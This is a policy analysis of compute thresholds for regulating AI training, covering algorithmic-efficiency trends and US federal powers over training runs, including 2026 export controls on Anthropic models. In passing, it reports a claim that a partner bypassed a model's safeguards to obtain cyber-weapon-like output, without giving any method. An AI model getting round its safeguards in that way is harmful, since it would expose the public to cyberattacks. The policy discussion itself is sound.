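The most general problem is algorithmic progress, meaning better data, network designs and training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

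Part of the disagreement may come from the scale at which researchers measure. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If this is common, a laboratory with huge clusters will see faster progress than a university department, and figures from the frontier will overstate how quickly the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls for everyone else.

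Progress seems to have accelerated in 2026. OpenAI published a measure of loss, on text from its own codebase, for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The data don't show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from larger runs. But a researcher at METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to efficiency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). McCandlish also says that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

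Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show the effect at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but in Epoch AI's test its benchmark scores matched those expected from a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese laboratory, was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 and scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. The same laboratory later built its reasoning model R1 on V3, a base model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet Epoch AI (2026) describes R1 as closing in on American frontier models released only months before.

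McCandlish's statement is stronger evidence about 10^26. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a quarter of that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so it does not depend on counting the main run alone. A commenter there pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26, because the statement covers only "most" models. Even so, a law exempting runs below 10^26 from pre-approval would have exempted most of this year's Claude models.

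Reinforcement learning can make models that looked alike after pre-training differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The American and European texts count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a threshold gives every operation the same weight, and one spent on reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one spent on pre-training. For a related reason, Epoch declined to estimate o3's compute from its scores. It judged that the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 operations.

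Copying an existing model's capabilities takes even less compute. A developer can distil a strong model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Without a clause like New York's on distilled models, a threshold counts the compute used to make the copy but omits most of the compute that produced its capabilities.

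Developers and users can also spend more computation after training ends, by letting a model reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that with this extra computation, a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative rather than experimental.

With this substitution, the user pays for extra computation with every answer. That expense would discourage someone who wanted to send a million tailored fraudulent emails, but it would matter much less to someone who needed one working design for a weapon.

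*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who concluded from problems like these that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later evidence supports her claim that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Whether a threshold fails as policy also depends on how the law treats the models it covers and whether any other trigger would work better.

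### How a fixed line ages

Suppose that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. This rate is within Epoch's range and at the bottom of the one in *The Closing Window*. After *t* years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^*t*

The compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2024, 1.1 × 10^25 by October 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. The last figure is well below the EU threshold, and the chips for a run of that size cost about $5 million. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026, just below the US threshold, gets a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods.

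The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row shows why the highest estimate should not be extrapolated. It implies that anyone could now train a model beyond GPT-4 for about $650 in chip rental, and there is no public sign of that. A 60-fold gain may apply only to particular abilities or a short burst of progress.

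A threefold yearly gain is compatible with Anthropic's disclosure. At that rate, matching Grok-3 would have taken about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by August 2026, slightly below the American threshold. The company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for March 2027 would be well above the threshold, but a competitor could produce an equally capable model a year later with 10^26 FLOP. The competitor would fall just outside the laws, which cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

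Lowering the threshold can keep up with algorithmic progress for a while. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that will be enough to match the capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 by around the end of 2031. A government can monitor large data centres, but not plausibly every chip. *The Closing Window* also concludes that governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible at some point if algorithmic progress continues unabated.

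Until then, a threshold can still provide time to prepare defences. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that scrutiny of the first models with a dangerous ability could let others prepare before the ability spreads. In the threefold case, the compute needed for an ability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two years.

### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Almost everyone who writes about thresholds wants lawmakers to update them. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, called numerical thresholds "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete" in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. It thinks that any threshold will go out of date, so a law should make its definitions quick and easy to change. People who favor updating thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them.

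Epoch AI points towards a higher threshold, because if hundreds of models exceed 10^26 by 2030, either the regulator has to grow or the threshold has to rise. Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, but since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than a proposal that would burden only rivals, although a company of Anthropic's size can bear compliance costs more easily than a smaller one.

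Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators fear a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. It has to rise with the largest models if legislators want officials to see whatever is new and poorly understood, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

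Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that rises automatically, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a stable number that a regulator could manage. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^26, and the law would no longer cover a model of 6 × 10^25, even though that model was no safer than before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may be keeping secret.

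Others adjust for efficiency with "effective compute", which multiplies the operations used in a run by the gain in efficiency since some base year. This would make old and new models comparable if experts agreed on the multiplier. Over three years, the low and high ends of Epoch's range give multipliers of about 6 and 149, so two experts could disagree by a factor of 25 about the same run's effective compute. A statute that lowered the threshold by a fixed proportion each year would have the same weakness.

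The remaining option is to let a person or body with up-to-date evidence decide. In California, the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* and sends recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold becomes outdated by a factor of three between reviews, before legislators have begun to debate a change. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set some of its thresholds by regulation, which is faster but gives officials more power over who is covered.

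### Filters and other triggers

Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first filter. LawAI makes this argument, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also treats compute as an initial metric. If a threshold covers a harmless video model, the regulator can review the model and exempt it.

The same reasoning does not apply to models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. A filter should therefore be set low, so that it misses few dangerous models even if it catches many harmless ones. This is acceptable when developers only have to send a form to an agency, but under a pre-approval rule the developers of every harmless model above the threshold must also wait for permission. The filter argument thus supports a low threshold for reporting much more strongly than for licensing.

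Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn say developers might deliberately stop training at the threshold, leaving models less reliable than further training would have made them. A burdensome requirement makes this more likely. A company seems unlikely to accept a worse product to avoid filing a report, but it might do so to avoid a delay of several months.

Many laws and bills combine a compute threshold with a financial test. While SB 53 was in the California legislature, lawmakers added a revenue test to avoid burdening small start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis. They first set it at $100 million a year and later raised it to $500 million. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue figure have lighter duties. A revenue test works badly for a company that has raised billions from investors but has no sales, because it treats that company like a small start-up.

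A spending test avoids that problem. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million in total over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. A dollar threshold also becomes outdated, though. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, $100 million buys more than twice as much after three years. Reaching the threshold therefore takes more computation each year, and inflation adjustments like those in SB 1047 would increase that amount further.

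Some proposals impose duties on companies and use compute only as one measure of a company's scale. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, staff numbers and training above 10^26 FLOP as measures of scale. To be covered, a company would also need to control AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

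California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would limit the share of such a company's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including experiments and running AI agents as well as training. Such a limit applies whether a company's next advance comes from one enormous run or a hundred small ones. The Newsom administration's recommendations of November 2026 went further, calling for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

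Company-based rules also have a gap, because they can miss a small group that modifies a powerful open model. In its 2025 comments, LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, arguing that compute is clear, measurable and verifiable and correlates with risk. Anthropic's disclosure has since weakened the evidence for that correlation, at least at the 10^26 threshold, but the other advantages remain.

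Testing what a model can do would be the most direct trigger, but pre-approval happens before there is a model to test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an intermediate approach. Developers would agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms, because a more efficient method lowers it without extra operations, and developers can measure it during a run.

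*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so companies limited in pre-training would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could manipulate the measure, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly. Different companies also measure loss on different text, so a legal limit would need a common test that none of them had trained on.

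A legislature might instead base the trigger on the tested abilities of the developer's previous model, which officials could check before a run. For example, a company whose last model could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities would need permission for its next large run, regardless of how many operations the run would use. This rule would miss a new developer's first model, so the law would still need a compute or spending threshold for companies with no previous model.

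## What federal agencies can do about training runs today

Congress has not given any agency authority over AI training as such, so an official who wants to stop a training run today has to rely on existing statutes. These give the executive branch broad powers over defence supplies, exports, foreign transactions, federal contracts and unfair business practices. Officials have already applied several of these powers to AI companies.

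The company that plans to start its run on 1 March 2027 needs to know whether each power covers training inside the United States, whether it lets officials demand information or refuse permission, and whether an agency has ever used it that way.

| Power | Does it cover domestic training? | Information or veto? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, given a link to national defence | Information; priority orders can also take up a company's capacity | Safety test reports from AI developers in 2024 |
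| Export Control Reform Act | Only where technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Both, but the veto is over the export | Licence requirement for two finished models in June 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only where a foreign country or national has an interest | Both, over transactions | Limits on investment in Chinese AI companies |
| Federal procurement | Only for companies that want federal business | Whatever terms the company accepts | Pentagon dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models |
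| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, if the training involves unfair or deceptive conduct | Information; orders after a violation | Orders to delete models trained on misused data |

### The Defense Production Act

Of the five powers, the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering a purely domestic training run.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey manufacturers. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration was extending the practice by requiring AI developers to hand over safety test results. A company that wilfully ignored such a demand would risk a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is small compared with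 the $432 million the company would pay to rent 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour, but the act also allows up to a year in prison.

Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept the government's orders and fill them before any others. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for half of the chips in the company's data centre, the run would take about 180 days instead of 90 and finish in late August instead of at the end of May. But the government would have to pay for the chips and have a defence use for them. If it ordered chips only to keep them idle, the company could argue in court that the order did nothing for national defence.

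The same section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An official might try to use this power to direct data centres away from large training runs. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic, so the power is not confined to weapons. The agency was directing scarce goods to people who needed them, however, and withholding chips from a civilian company when the government does not need them would be much harder to call an allocation.

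The clearest threat to use the act against an AI developer came in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make the company supply the models on the Pentagon's terms. He then turned to procurement powers, so no court decided whether the act would have allowed him to compel supply. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without those restrictions. Even if the government had won that argument, it would have gained only a power to compel supply, which an official could not use to forbid a training run.

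In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. That history would help the government show that AI falls within the act. It is little guide to whether the act permits prohibitions, since a company that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a company that received an order would first check whether the relevant section was still in force.

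### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, and refuse to grant it. The department's Export Administration Regulations set out the details.

These controls apply to exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term does not cover a company moving a model between its own data centres in Texas and Ohio. A company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there does not export anything, however much compute it uses.

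Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export". Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on model weights would therefore apply to sharing them with any employee who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If the Commerce Department imposed such a control in February, the company could still start its run on 1 March, but it would have to keep those employees away from the weights or obtain licences for them. AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, so the control could delay a run even if no official refused permission for it.

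### The AI Diffusion Rule

The only federal rule that has combined a compute threshold with a licence requirement for AI models was an export control. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published those weights.

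The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone abroad could already download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the real threshold would have risen as open models improved. US companies could send weights to 18 close allies without applying for a licence if they met certain conditions. The department also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad with American chips. When it issued the rule, no publicly known model had reached 10^26.

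The rule would have affected the March run only after training. The company could have started on 1 March without telling anyone and used the finished model in its own American data centres. It would have needed a licence only to copy the weights to a data centre in a country such as Brazil. An official could have kept the weights out of that country by refusing the licence, but the model would still exist. A training licence would have required the company to apply before training began.

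The other half of the rule did affect training abroad, by capping the number of advanced chips that most countries could import at roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with ways to obtain more. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size takes about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. The cap would have slowed the largest runs in those countries but still allowed a run at the American threshold.

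On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Lawyers describe this differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, says BIS rescinded the rule in May, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Both descriptions fit what the department did. Rozenshtein says that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, which is too early. The difference between rescission and non-enforcement could matter, since an administration can resume enforcing a dormant rule faster than it can write a new one.

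### The letter to Anthropic

A year later, the same department used a much quicker tool, the "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without publishing a draft or taking comments, and it had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic received one on the evening of 12 June 2026. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, and Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline.

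Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for the letter because the letter also covered Canadians and Germans.

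The harder question for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

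The government has two plausible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its answers, so access may transfer the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export. The second reply, which Rozenshtein considers, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as a working method of attacking a computer network. This fits the regulations better, but on its own it would justify controls only on dangerous answers. To justify blocking all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers.

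The two sides disagreed about this. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

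On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* noted that this did little to settle whether export controls were the right tool. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the department had not put the controls through an interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026), which described the controls as temporary.

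Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law. Even if courts accept that use, it applies to an existing model and the people who want to use it. The company in the example could receive the same letter on 28 February and begin training the next day, as long as it kept controlled technology from foreign nationals.

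### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and can demand records of those transactions.

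"Interest" has a broad meaning in sanctions law, so the president could probably block a Gulf investment fund's stake in the data centre or a Chinese firm's order for the model. He could block very little if an American company trained its own model on its own chips with American money.

IEEPA was nevertheless the legal basis for the Treasury rule that prohibits some American investments in Chinese AI companies above a compute threshold when that rule took effect. The rule does not apply to training in the United States. In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed using IEEPA to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train certain large models. That proposal did not take effect under Biden. It would have revealed some training runs inside the United States, but only those of foreign customers, and it would not have required anyone to get permission before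 training.

Congress has also barred the president from using the act to control "informational materials", such as books and films, and Anthropic's customer argues that a model and its answers fall into that category. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, holding six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs.

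The ruling leaves the president's power to prohibit foreign transactions intact, so it does not end emergency controls on AI. The justices accepted that he may block imports outright under the act, and the dissenters thought it odd that he could ban a product but not tax it. But the Court declined to find a large new power in the general word "regulate", which suggests how it might treat a training licence, since the president would have to rely on the same word to require one.

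### The government as a customer

Federal agencies can attach conditions to their AI purchases. A contract could require the supplier to report its training compute, allow inspections or even seek consent before a large run, but companies that do not want federal business would not be bound by these terms.

It is uncertain how far the president can push such terms. He sets general procurement policy under a 1949 statute meant to make government buying economical and efficient. When President Biden required the employees of federal contractors to be vaccinated against Covid-19, two federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement, partly because they found its connection to economical buying too weak. A rule that contractors must report the size of their training runs would have a stronger connection, since an agency has reason to know how a supplier built the product it is buying.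 A veto over models the government does not intend to buy would be harder to justify.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the government's power to refuse to buy. After Anthropic held to its restrictions in February 2026, Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Applied literally, the ban could have stopped Anthropic's training runs, because the company rents computing capacity from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors. But the statutes behind such designations cover what goes into government systems, and they do not clearly let the Pentagon control a supplier's dealings with unrelated customers. Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

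Procurement can influence a developer that no regulation covers, at least if the developer already sells to the government, because few of the largest developers would readily give up federal contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were offering the administration ideas so that they would keep getting those contracts.

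### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban applies to most companies, including AI developers, and is not limited to matters of defence or foreign trade.

Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It could presumably ask similar companies about planned training runs, as long as the questions related to business conduct within its remit.

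The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a model because of how a company trained it. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' photographs, after the FTC accused it of misleading those customers. Such an order is severe, but it comes after training and depends on what the company did with people's data, regardless of the size of the run.

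To require permission in advance, the FTC would have to treat large runs as unfair in themselves. The act defines an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A run that has not started has injured nobody, and people dispute whether its product will. The commission's recent experience with ambitious rules is also discouraging. In 2024 it used a different part of the same act to ban most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside before it took effect, holding that the commission lacked the power to issue it, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

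### Could an agency build a licence on an old statute?

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring its approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, citing the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate" facilities. If the department refused a company's application and the company sued, two recent developments in administrative law would make the department's position hard to defend.

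The first is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. It ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts had for forty years accepted the responsible agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Under *Chevron*, the department could have argued that "allocate" might reasonably include withholding data centres from dangerous uses. Now it has to convince the court that this is the best reading.

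Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", which requires more than a plausible reading of the statute. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an environmental rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. The justices are especially suspicious when an agency bases its claim on an old statute it has never used that way, or when Congress has considered granting the power and declined.

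A federal training licence would raise most of these suspicions. It would let one department decide which companies may build the next generation of a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Nobody has used the Defense Production Act to license civilian research in more than seventy years. When Congress wanted to require licences for nuclear reactors and approval for new drugs, it said so plainly in statute. The company could also argue that the bills now before Congress to create AI permits would be unnecessary if the department already had this power.

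The government could argue that the rule affects very few people, because only a handful of companies can train above 10^26, but the money involved makes this unconvincing. National security is a better argument, because courts tend to trust the president's judgement of foreign threats, and some justices think the major questions doctrine should not apply in that area at all. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. That division may not help the department much, because "allocate" does not normally mean "forbid", which is a problem for it even on an ordinary reading.

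The government has more discretion under export law because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. *Loper Bright* rested on that Act, so the government can argue that the decision does not directly apply to export controls. The exemption also leaves a company challenging an export order with fewer grounds to sue on. But export law is one of the powers that do not cover domestic training, and the exemption does not change that.

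In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that kind of power and had chosen other methods. A presidential order to halt a training run would be open to the same objection, unless Congress changed the law or the order fell within one of the narrower powers above. Even a licensing requirement authorised by Congress might face separate free-speech objections.

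A duty to report would be much more likely to survive a court challenge, because section 705 expressly mentions information and the burden on companies is small. Agencies can therefore probably find out about the March run under existing law, but they probably cannot forbid it.

Courts take time to block an order, though, and a company may obey it in the meantime. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving the June letter, and the customer sued eleven days later. If the company in the example received a legally doubtful order on 28 February and paused its run for a month until a judge suspended the order, it would pay for idle chips the whole time.

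### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the current review of new models, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. Both the May draft and the final order rejected that approach.

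The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. It directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore be covered while one trained with 10^27 is not. Because the tests are classified, a company may be unable to predict whether its model will be covered, but it can ask during development.

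The government gets 30 days of access to a model before it goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order's wording implies that public release would come later still, though some summaries, including the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), describe the access as 30 days before public release. If a developer finished a model on 1 June, gave the government its 30 days and then let trusted partners test it for another month, the public would get the model at the end of July. The order doesn't limit how long the second stage can last.

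The disclaimer in Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development or release of AI models. "Development" presumably includes training, so the disclaimer covers the March run. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the order "prohibits" such a requirement, which is too strong, because the disclaimer only prevents officials from citing Section 3 as their authority. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not rely on the disclaimer in court.

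The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the agencies had finished, but the official who confirmed it gave no details. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out cheaper open models. The exemption would spare small developers, but cheaper open models could later gain the abilities of covered ones. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

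The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework's review could miss risks if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short to test them. Outsiders cannot check either point because the framework's text is not public.

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

Critics argue that companies now need the government's permission to release a powerful model, regardless of the order's wording. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, makes this case at length. Conner wrote both this piece and the *Lawfare* article, so they are not independent support.

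Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the arrangement as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

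The administration replies that taking part is voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also notes that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On this view, the letter to Anthropic was a separate response to a specific security problem, under a different law, and OpenAI agreed to a request. This view has some support, since the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and it relaxed the controls on Mythos within two weeks.

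The reply is correct about the law, but the evidence favours the critics on whether a company can refuse in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks also says that the government made a request before it used export controls. OpenAI received its own request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic when it refused.

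The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael, a senior defence official, later promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which agreed the recent safety deadlines with six companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September accord behind those deadlines as self-regulation. That description fits the accord's text, but the companies were dealing with officials who could make their products hard to sell.

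"Licensing" is still an imperfect name for this, because a company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expects a decision by some date and can appeal against a refusal. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had none of these protections. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against political favouritism.

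The events in this dispute all concern finished models. The six companies' new deadlines, as Stan lists them, cover safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews. None of them limits the size of a training run or requires notice of one.

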